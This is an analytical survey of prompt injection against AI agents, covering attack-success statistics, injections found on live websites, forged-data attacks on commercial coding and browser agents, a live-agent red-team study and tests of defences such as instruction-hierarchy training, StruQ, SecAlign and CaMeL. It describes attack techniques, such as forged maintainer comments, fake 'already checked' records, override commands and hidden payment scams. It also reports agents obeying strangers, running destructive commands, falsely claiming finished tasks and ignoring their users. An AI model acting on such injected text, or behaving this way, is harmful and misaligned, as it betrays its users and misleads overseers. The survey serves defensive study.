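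If every try on Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, attackers who succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries would succeed in about 26% within 320. They succeeded in 34%, perhaps because they learned as they went, although with 100 scenarios some of the gap could be chance. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation predicts 90%, which matches the observed figure. That match may be partly luck, since learning speeds up later successes while the difficulty of the remaining scenarios slows them down.

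Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without the separate defences that Google normally runs around them. A model that logs a blood pressure reading for a stranger might still refuse to send the stranger money. The researchers also ran a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual defences. GLM-5.3, the attacker, had up to 25 tries per scenario and succeeded in six of the 80.

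## What has been observed in deployed agents

Evidence about agents in ordinary use is patchier than evidence from benchmarks, where the experimenter writes the attacks, picks the agents and counts every attempt. Researchers have searched the web for injected text, attacked products already in use, and let people interact freely with running agents to see what goes wrong. A search can find injections that no agent ever obeyed. Attacking a product can prove that it can fail, but the researcher usually plays both the attacker and the victim.

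### Injections on the open web

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post of April 2026 for the security company Forcepoint, described ten injections on live websites. They included requests to send $5,000 through PayPal, delete files, and credit a blog's author. Nine of the ten were invisible to people reading the page. Four imitated a trusted speaker or appealed to someone's authority:

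- a note in a page's code, addressed to AI assistants in the manner of a system directive, asked for a secret key;
- a hidden passage claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page;
- a fake system override sent agents to the site's administration page for a supposed security assessment;
- another note in a page's code imitated a system prompt and what Sewani describes as an internal Anthropic control code, to make the model refuse to respond.

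Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but some look more like jokes, protests or puzzles. The copyright passage includes a request for a poem about corn, and the fake system prompt is labelled "AI funnies". The request for a key mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a security puzzle. Sewani concludes that every case ends with a real-world action, but he reports no test on an agent and no victim.

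Zscaler, another security company, did run tests. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, covered in July by Mascellino (2026) in an article of the same title, describes two campaigns. In the first, a website posed as documentation for a Python package. Hidden text told agents that a licence key was missing and presented a $3 payment as the way to fix the error. This is close to a doubt claim about the agent's work, and it's plausible because coding agents often run into real errors like this.

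Zscaler gave an agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it in a sandbox on 26 models. Four made the payment the scam page requested: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15% of the models, but Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each one, so the success rate per attempt is unknown. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but these are not evidence that an agent paid, because they were larger than the amount the page requested and the page also asked human developers for money.

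The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with a claim that the fake site was the authoritative one. Zscaler asked the 26 models which sites were trustworthy.

| What the model could read | Models that accepted the fake site |
| --- | --- |
| The fake site and the official one | None |
| The fake site and other web sources | GPT-5.4 |
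| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A trusted reference prevented both errors. The advice is sensible because a false identity is much easier to spot beside the real one. However, the experiment adds little support for it, since only one model failed in each of the other conditions. Both companies sell protection against these attacks and advertise it at the end of their posts, so independent counts are more useful for judging how common the attacks are.

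### Independent counts

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the 27,860 matches in groups or one by one and found that 12,075 were real injections. Many of the others came from tutorials, documentation and articles about prompt injection.

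The real injections were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

Two more sources, which scan internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387. The table shows how often each technique appeared, and one injection can use several.

| Technique | Injections | Share of total | Websites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
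| Command to override earlier instructions | 15,309 | 99.5% | 2,034 |
| Lifting of restrictions | 6,694 | 43.5% | 1,821 |
| Appeal to authority or urgency | 2,864 | 18.6% | 127 |
| Request to play a role | 325 | 2.1% | 47 |
| New identity for the model | 95 | 0.6% | 18 |

The first row partly reflects the search, which included many variants of the override command. The search would probably have missed a calm sentence saying that the user has changed the request, so Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The low count for new identities is more informative, because the search did include phrases that change the model's role. It suggests that people who write injections for the open web seldom tell a model that it is someone else, at least in the usual wording.

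Website operators had written 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, and visitors' comments contained under 2%. Many injections seemed designed to stop AI systems from copying a site or to expose them when they did. The most common one was a request for random numbers. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to extract secrets such as system prompts or access keys.

Google had also searched Common Crawl and, again, found educational pages that looked like attacks. SecurityWeek reports that Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove them, and that the remaining injections included pranks, search-engine tricks, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company as finding no significant number of advanced attacks, but Khodayari and colleagues cite Google figures showing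 that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither search covered much of social media, where strangers write most of the text.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page was plain text and 1.1% when its HTML code was included, perhaps because the code shows that the text is hidden. Part of the difference arose because long HTML pages were often too long for a model to read and produced an error. In six runs, the model identified the injection and followed it anyway, as Fisher had also observed.

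In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus (2026) served real visitors to his web pages one of three hidden texts, chosen at random, for 11 days in April. Each contained an instruction for agents to open an address on his site and include in the request a code identifying the text and the agent's own name. He logged 48 requests from outside. Eleven included the code, but none of those included a real name.

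The text that imitated a system reminder drew six of the eleven requests, the one that imitated tool calls drew three, and the plain one drew two. This order is consistent with the results of the experiments on role spoofing, but with so few requests it could easily be due to chance.

It's also doubtful that a language model made these requests. Web crawlers routinely collect addresses from pages and open them without interpreting the text. OpenAI's crawler left the name blank or sent the placeholder unchanged, as simple link-following software would. Monperrus counts this as carrying out the instruction, but he classes another crawler's requests as link-following, even though some of them also contained the placeholder. The experiment ended when someone reported the hidden text to his hosting provider as a policy violation.

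### Forged facts in shipped products

Almost all the injections found in these searches are instructions to the agent. An attacker can also leave the user's request unchanged and falsify the facts the agent uses to carry it out. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection and demonstrate it on several commercial agents.

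When an agent reads email, each message is a record with several fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, so the agent has reason to trust it, but the sender can write anything in the body. Punctuation separates the fields. An ordinary program reads that punctuation by strict rules, but a language model infers the structure, so an attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one message and the start of another from a different sender. The imitation doesn't have to be exact. In tests on GPT-5.2 with JSON data, the attack worked 38.8% of the time even with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. Accuracy mattered more with web page data, where the correct punctuation worked every time and inexact versions worked 20% to 53% of the time.

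Choi and colleagues describe the difference from ordinary prompt injection in a formula, given here in slightly simplified notation. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text. In both attacks, *A* is inside *U*. An ordinary injection succeeds when the model responds as if *A* were an instruction:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

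A data injection succeeds when the model responds as if *A* were trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The instruction hierarchy is meant to prevent the first error. An agent that makes the second error is still following the user's instructions, and even a model that never follows instructions in a tool result can make it.

| Where the attacker writes | What the text forges | What the agent does | Products affected |
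| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product review | A harmless button with the number of a real one | Clicks "Buy Now" while trying to read more reviews | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| Comment on a software bug | A second comment, by one of the project's maintainers | Runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Description of a proposed code change | A record that the agent has already fetched the code and found it harmless | Merges malicious code | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

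The forged comment is an identity claim about a speaker. Because strangers can comment on a public bug report, the developer sensibly tells the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix. This gives the maintainer some authority, which the attacker exploits by forging the maintainer's name. The forged record resembles the doubt claim that a task is finished, but it marks only the safety check as finished and leaves the agent to complete the rest.

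Asking the user for confirmation didn't solve the problem. Claude in Chrome's confirmation prompt did not show which element the agent would click. The coding agents' explanations for running a command repeated the forged facts, so a user who relied on them would probably approve it. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the fake button because it gives page elements random labels that an attacker can't predict.

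Choi and colleagues also tested the attack in simulation, on an adapted version of AgentDojo. Against an agent running on GPT-5.2, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded, compared with only 0.2% of 935 ordinary ones. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because developers have had time to train against the benchmark's ordinary injections, while the data injections were new. Some data injections also counted as successful even if all they did was make the agent's answer wrong, for example by adding a fake transaction to a total.

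A filter trained to recognise ordinary injections detected none of the 108 data injections. Only one defence, which tracked the origin of every piece of data, stopped them all, but it reduced the share of users' tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

The attacker has to know how the target agent formats its data, which is easy to find out for open-source tools but harder when the formatting happens on a company's servers. Choi told The Hacker News that his team had extracted such hidden formats from GPT, Claude and Gemini models by jailbreaking them. He also said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, and that he knew of no fix. The Hacker News knew of no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

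The same article mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An email could make the assistant leak internal files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and again there was no report of real abuse.

### People working on live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers used, pressured and tried to break them. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source harness, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, persistent memory, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Each also had an owner who had set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could write to it in the same channels.

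A deployed agent has to work out who is entitled to instruct it. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. One of their eleven main case studies is about someone impersonating an agent's owner, and they list identity spoofing among the vulnerabilities they found. Across the case studies, agents also obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and lost partial control of their systems.

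Under pressure, an agent could act drastically without achieving what the person wanted. In a conflict over keeping something confidential, one agent disabled its entire email client because it had no tool for deleting emails. It did not reliably check that the sensitive information was gone.

The study also includes a case about harm to an agent and an appendix on the ethics of gaslighting (manipulating someone into doubting their own memory or judgement). Case reports can't isolate the effect of sustained blame, because there is no matching conversation without it. CAVE-BENCH did group its accusations by strength, and damage was most common after a repeated accusation.

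Some agents resisted. In one case, an agent rejected a social engineering attempt, and in another, an agent refused to help forge an email. The researchers chose their cases for what they illustrate, so we can't infer from the balance of failures and refusals how often either happens.

OpenClaw's design could also make a false claim last longer. It keeps an agent's persona and operating instructions in text files and adds them to the model's input on every turn. The agents could edit these files, so people could change them through conversation. An attacker who persuaded an agent to write a false claim into one of them would no longer have to repeat it, because the model would receive it along with the agent's instructions.

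Shapira and colleagues caution against reading human psychology into the results. When they write that an agent "believed" or "refused" something, they mean only what it did and what it reported about itself. The results therefore don't show that an agent feels guilty when it gives in after repeated blame. It may have learned that people who are blamed usually apologise and make amends, or it may treat each complaint as a new instruction.

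The researchers deliberately gave the agents unrestricted tools, and some agents had full administrator rights. The researchers point out that a single example is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. That is a good reason to run such a study, but the study doesn't show how often the same thing would happen to a careful owner.

### Why there is no rate of harm

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm, because no figures are available for how often agents read injected text or how often harm followed.

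Many failures probably go unnoticed. In several of Shapira's cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not, so a count based on agents' reports would miss these failures. A data injection can be even harder to notice, because the agent still does the job the user asked for. Companies also have little incentive to publicise attacks that embarrassed them.

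Incident records can also include harm that nobody has documented. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), whose AI-generated summary attributes financial losses to the two campaigns Zscaler described. The only fraudulent payments Zscaler reported were made by its own test agents, with no real money at risk.

The number of attempts is just as uncertain, and combining the available figures would be misleading. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection and models follow 1.6% of them, an agent would follow one injection for about every eight million pages it reads. But agents don't read pages at random. The scammers in Zscaler's first campaign used search-engine tricks to reach agents looking for a particular package, and an attacker who emails one company's agent doesn't need a web page. The 1.6% also comes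 from models that were only writing summaries and couldn't spend money or delete files.

A company that runs agents could measure how often its agents encounter injections and how often they obey them. Its harness can record everything an agent reads, so the company could look for injections in those records. It could also plant harmless injections in the pages and emails an agent reads and see whether the agent obeys. It would need to check the resulting state of its systems, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

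## Tests of defences

Developers can train a model to follow the instruction hierarchy, or change how it receives text from different sources. They can also build software around the model that looks for injections, or that limits what the agent can do even if injected text misleads the model.

Any of these defences can make an agent less useful, so a test has to measure both how often attacks succeed and how much of the user's work the agent still completes.

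### Training on the instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. The first kind contained instructions the model should follow. They split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts with different ranks, and the model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. The second kind contained instructions the model should ignore, and it learned to answer as if they had not been there. Another language model, rewarded for misleading GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the injections for web search results.

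The model's resistance was up to 63% higher on the main tests than that of a version trained without these examples, and up to 34% higher on kinds of attack missing from the training data, such as injections from tools other than the browser. But the model also refused or ignored harmless requests more often in two tests, one with ordinary questions about the system message and one with permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks.

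OpenAI's newer training data includes examples meant to prevent such refusals. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicting instructions, using tasks that a short program can grade. For example, a system message bans a word, and a lower-ranked message tries to make the model use it. During training, an attacking model writes the lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and revises it based on the result. GPT-5 Mini then answers the final message and earns a reward if it follows the system message's rule. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means the model followed the wrong instruction.

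| Measure | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to OpenAI's fixed set of agent injections | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Correct handling of permitted requests from the game Tensor Trust | 91% | 90% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

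Resistance also improved against an attack absent from the training data, in which a fake system message gives the attacker authority. This attack makes a claim about the speaker's identity, but the main tests mostly covered conflicts between system or developer messages and user messages, not conflicts with tool results.

Some of the training examples were harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these examples out, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for handling permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

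Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. Each person worked on assigned combinations of a model and a type of task, with a bonus for success. They succeeded in 36.2% of assignments against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. Success per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, even though people made more attempts on the trained model. The 100% score on fixed injections therefore doesn't mean the model follows the hierarchy perfectly.

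The way Guo and colleagues formalise the hierarchy also leaves a gap. Their rule starts with all possible replies and narrows them down, one role at a time, from system to tool:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets share at least one reply; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

Here *B*ᵢ₋₁ contains the replies still allowed, and *C*ᵢ contains those that satisfy the next role's instructions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an injected instruction. If the instruction is to write a poem and no summary, no reply satisfies both requests, and the rule drops the injected one. If the instruction is to write a poem after the summary, some replies satisfy both, so the rule, taken literally, requires the poem. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this by giving tool results no authority, but training only on conflicts might not teach a model to reject requests that fit the user's task, the kind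 that worked best in Fisher's main test.

Other recent training methods also focus on conflicts between system and user instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how the two instructions relate before they answer. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a program for each instruction to produce the preferred and rejected answers.

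All instruction-hierarchy training depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to anything under a privileged label. If the harness puts untrusted text in a system message, the training makes the model more likely to obey it.

### Separating instructions from data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) treats prompt injection like older attacks on databases, which exploit programs that mix commands and data in one string. StruQ takes the application's instruction and the outside data separately, marks each with reserved tokens, and removes any text from the data that could pass for those markers. Chen and colleagues trained a model to follow only the instruction part. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they added to that data either an extra instruction or a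 forged answer followed by a new instruction.

The tests covered two 7-billion-parameter models and 208 tasks, mostly attempts to make the model print a fixed phrase. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra request | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
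| Forged answer, then a new task | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Text that another language model wrote and revised | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Automated search using the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The forged answer, which resembles Chen and Yao's attack, worked eight times as often as the open command on the undefended Llama. StruQ stopped the forged answer completely, but its training data included attacks of the same kind. StruQ was much less effective against the automated search.

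Warnings in the prompt were less effective. Telling the model beforehand not to follow instructions in the data lowered the forged answer's success rate on Llama from 96% to 83%. Repeating the original task after the data lowered it to 39%.

StruQ hardly changed how often a judge preferred the models' answers to those of a reference model, but the test covered single replies, not agents using tools.

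StruQ's training shows the model which answer to give, but not which answer to avoid. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, gave the model both. For an input *x* that contains an injection, *y*₊ is an answer to the real instruction and *y*₋ an answer to the injected one. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)])

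Here π is the probability that the model gives a given answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. At the start the two ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

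In its developers' tests, SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 0% and that of most automated ones to below 10%. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues later attacked StruQ and SecAlign with full access to the models and reached success rates of up to 70% (*May I have your Attention?*, 2025). Most attackers have that access only when a model is downloadable, not when it is closed.

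### A defence that ignored the user

SecAlign also worsened agents' performance. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), a team that includes some of SecAlign's creators, found in *Meta-SecAlign* that the training examples always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. In AgentDojo, the user's request is in that position because it follows a system message full of instructions.

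In one case, a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The model returned an empty reply without opening the file, so it never read any text by an attacker.

The fix was to put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. The table shows AgentDojo results for Llama 3.3 70B. Both defended versions were trained on answers the original model generated.

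| Measure | Original model | Injections at the end | Positions varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| User tasks completed, under attack | 43.4% | 14.9% | 79.5% |
| Attack success rate | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |

The version that ignored its user was the safest if judged only by attack success rate. In the last column, the defended model completed far more tasks than the original, so the training must have changed something besides its resistance to attacks. The 1.9% is for fixed attacks, but the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat a Meta SecAlign model.

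In the exam-question test by Li and colleagues, a Mistral model trained with SecAlign showed a similar shortcut, refusing to answer the second of two harmless questions 89.6% of the time. This could be a serious problem for genuine corrections, which nearly always come after the instruction or work they correct.

### Role embeddings and separate streams

Reserved markers appear only at the boundaries between messages. A role embedding instead adds a signal to every token. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) numbers the roles, for example system 0, user 1, data 2 and output 3, and the model learns a list of numbers for each:

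input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

The software chooses the role number, so nothing an attacker writes on a web page can change it. But the model still has to learn to rely on that number more than on the style of the text, which Ye and colleagues found had more influence than ordinary labels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines role embeddings with reserved markers and a version of SecAlign's preference training, for a five-level hierarchy.

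*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each role its own stream. At each step, the model reads the next token from every input stream and can write one to every output stream, so it can think or reply while still reading. Each stream has its own position numbers and a learned embedding, but each token can draw on earlier tokens in all the streams.

To test security, Su and colleagues trained two small models on the same ordinary instruction data, either joined into one stream or split into system, user and assistant streams. The training data contained no attacks. The table shows rounded attack success rates.

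| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Separate streams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect injections adapted from StruQ | 76% | 42% | 81% | 42% |
| Tensor Trust | 76% | 55% | 75% | 47% |
| Gandalf, a game of extracting a password | 98% | 96% | 99% | 96% |

Neither model became noticeably worse at following ordinary instructions. The improvement is large for a method that uses no attack examples, but two in five indirect injections still worked, and results on Gandalf barely changed. Su and colleagues placed the attacks in the user stream and had no stream for tool results. Part of the gain may come from marking every token with its role, which role embeddings do without separate streams. Comparing the two methods on the same model would show whether it does.

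### Detectors and false alarms

A detector reads a tool result, the model's activations or the finished reply, and raises an alarm if it finds signs of an injection. Its value depends on how rare injections are. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool results, 10 of which contain injections, and a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. On average, it will raise about 100 false alarms and 9.5 correct ones.

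| | Number | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results with an injection | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless results | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

Only about 9% of the alarms are real (9.5 of about 109). Catching every injection would barely change that share, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to about 49%. If the role-probe detector by Edelman and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 0.14%, which its tests can't rule out, about 41% of its alarms would be real.

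The average rate can also obscure which harmless text the detector flags. Suppose 50 of the 9,990 harmless results contain genuine corrections, and the detector flags 20 of them along with 80 other harmless results. Its false-alarm rate is still about 1%, but it blocks 40% of the genuine corrections. Corrections are especially likely to be flagged because they use the same words as attacks. Li and colleagues gave "override" as an example of a word that can make a defended model refuse harmless text.

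Guo and colleagues tested a monitor in which a second copy of the model reads the whole conversation and judges whether the reply followed the hierarchy. On fixed attacks, adding safeguards like this one to the trained GPT-5 Mini brought little gain in robustness and a larger loss in general performance. The monitor was more promising against attackers who revised their attempts. An automated attacker improved more slowly, and human attackers succeeded on 7.1% of assignments, down from 11.7%.

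The fall in human success could still be due to chance. With about 265 assignments per condition, the 4.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.9 points, even if all assignments were independent. The test also counted an attack as failed whenever the monitor flagged it, but didn't show how many harmless replies the monitor would block in ordinary use.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent safety, notes that a detector's measured usefulness depends on which attacks the benchmark includes and on how much it matters when harmless tasks are blocked. The separate defences that Google runs around Gemini also let some attacks through in the small test by Kurakin and colleagues.

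### Limiting what injected text can cause

Another approach is to accept that some injections will mislead the model and to limit the consequences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 papers on defences, includes methods that control how information flows and which tools an agent may use. The idea is older than language models, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work on secure information flow from 1976 alongside recent designs for agents.

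CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, splits the agent's work between two models. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a printing company.

1. The first model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. The second model reads the email and returns the two values. It has no tools.
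3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the software checks a policy, such as a rule that an account number from an email must match a saved supplier.

An attacker can write in the email that the agent is really a different assistant, or that the owner has cancelled the request. This may mislead the second model, but that model can't add a step to the program, and the first model never receives the claim. The attacker can still supply a false account number. Security then depends on the policy, which must not authorise a payment based only on a number from an email.

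This protection makes the agent less flexible. If the owner asks it to read a customer's ticket and do whatever is needed, the first model can't write the whole program in advance, because the steps depend on text it isn't allowed to read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes isolating outside text as effective but says that it complicates the system and makes information from different sources harder to combine. In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, tracking the origin of all data greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

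### The cost of refusing genuine corrections

An agent loses less by distrusting claims about its identity than by distrusting corrections. It rarely needs to learn its identity from a web page, because the operator can put its name and duties in the system message. The main exception is a system in which several agents pass work to each other, but the harness can deliver those handovers. A correction from an outside source may be true, since a supplier may really have changed its bank account or a test may really have found a bug.

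Suppose a shop's agent receives 100 notices that its refund rule has changed. Of these, 20 are true and 80 are forged, and the agent can't tell them apart by their wording.

| Policy | Forged changes accepted | Genuine changes refused | Questions to the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept every notice | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject every notice | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Confirm every notice | 0 | 0 | 100 |

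The last row assumes that the operator always answers correctly. The question has to go through a channel that the sender of the notice can't write to, such as a page where only the operator can log in. The harness should send the question, record the answer and change the rule, because an attacker could forge an approval that the model merely read in its input. The question should also show the exact change or tool call, because the agents' explanations in Choi and colleagues' tests repeated the forged facts.

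Asking the user to confirm moves the work to a person, and an attacker can add to that work by sending more notices. In the detector example, a user asked about each of the 109 alarms would be right to approve about 100 of them, and may soon approve the rest without reading them. An agent working overnight with nobody available to answer has to wait or continue under the old rule.

Operators can avoid most of these questions by making real changes to the agent's rules through the authenticated channel. The agent can then ignore notices about its rules that appear in customer tickets, or collect them in one daily message. For other decisions, it can ask only before actions that are hard to undo. Wallace and colleagues also suggested asking users to approve certain actions.

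Authentication can prove that a manager sent a complaint about a firewall rule, but not that the rule caused the problem. The agent has to check the evidence for that. The written rule and gates that Mao and colleagues tried on CAVE-BENCH encourage this check, but they may leave some real faults unrepaired.

### What a credible test reports

A defence may look strong because its designers tested it against weak attackers. A credible report states what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had and whether they could revise them, and ideally includes attacks by people who did not build the defence. SecAlign's own tests already included automated searches, but a different search by Pandya and colleagues was much more effective.

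Tests should also include types of attack that were absent from training, and should measure usefulness on the kind of work the model is meant to do. For agents, that means completing tasks with tools, both with and without an attack.

| Defence | Attackers who adapt | Attack types absent from training | Measure of usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StruQ | Automated, plus imitated markers | Yes | Single replies |
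| Meta-SecAlign | Automated | Yes | Single replies and agent tasks |
| IH-Challenge | Automated and human | Yes | Chat, exams and permitted requests |
| Separate streams | None | All, since training had no attacks | Instruction following |

None of these tests measures how an agent responds to a genuine correction. The closest is Guo and colleagues' test of permitted requests, in which the higher-ranked message actually allows what the user asks for, such as revealing a PIN.

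A similar test for corrections would use matched pairs. In one version, the operator changes a refund rule through the authenticated channel, and in the other, the same words appear in a customer's ticket. The agent should adopt the change only when it comes from the operator. For corrections to finished work, both versions would contain the same bug report, but the bug would exist in only one, and the agent could run a test to check. The results would give the shares of genuine and false corrections the agent accepted, and the number of questions it asked.
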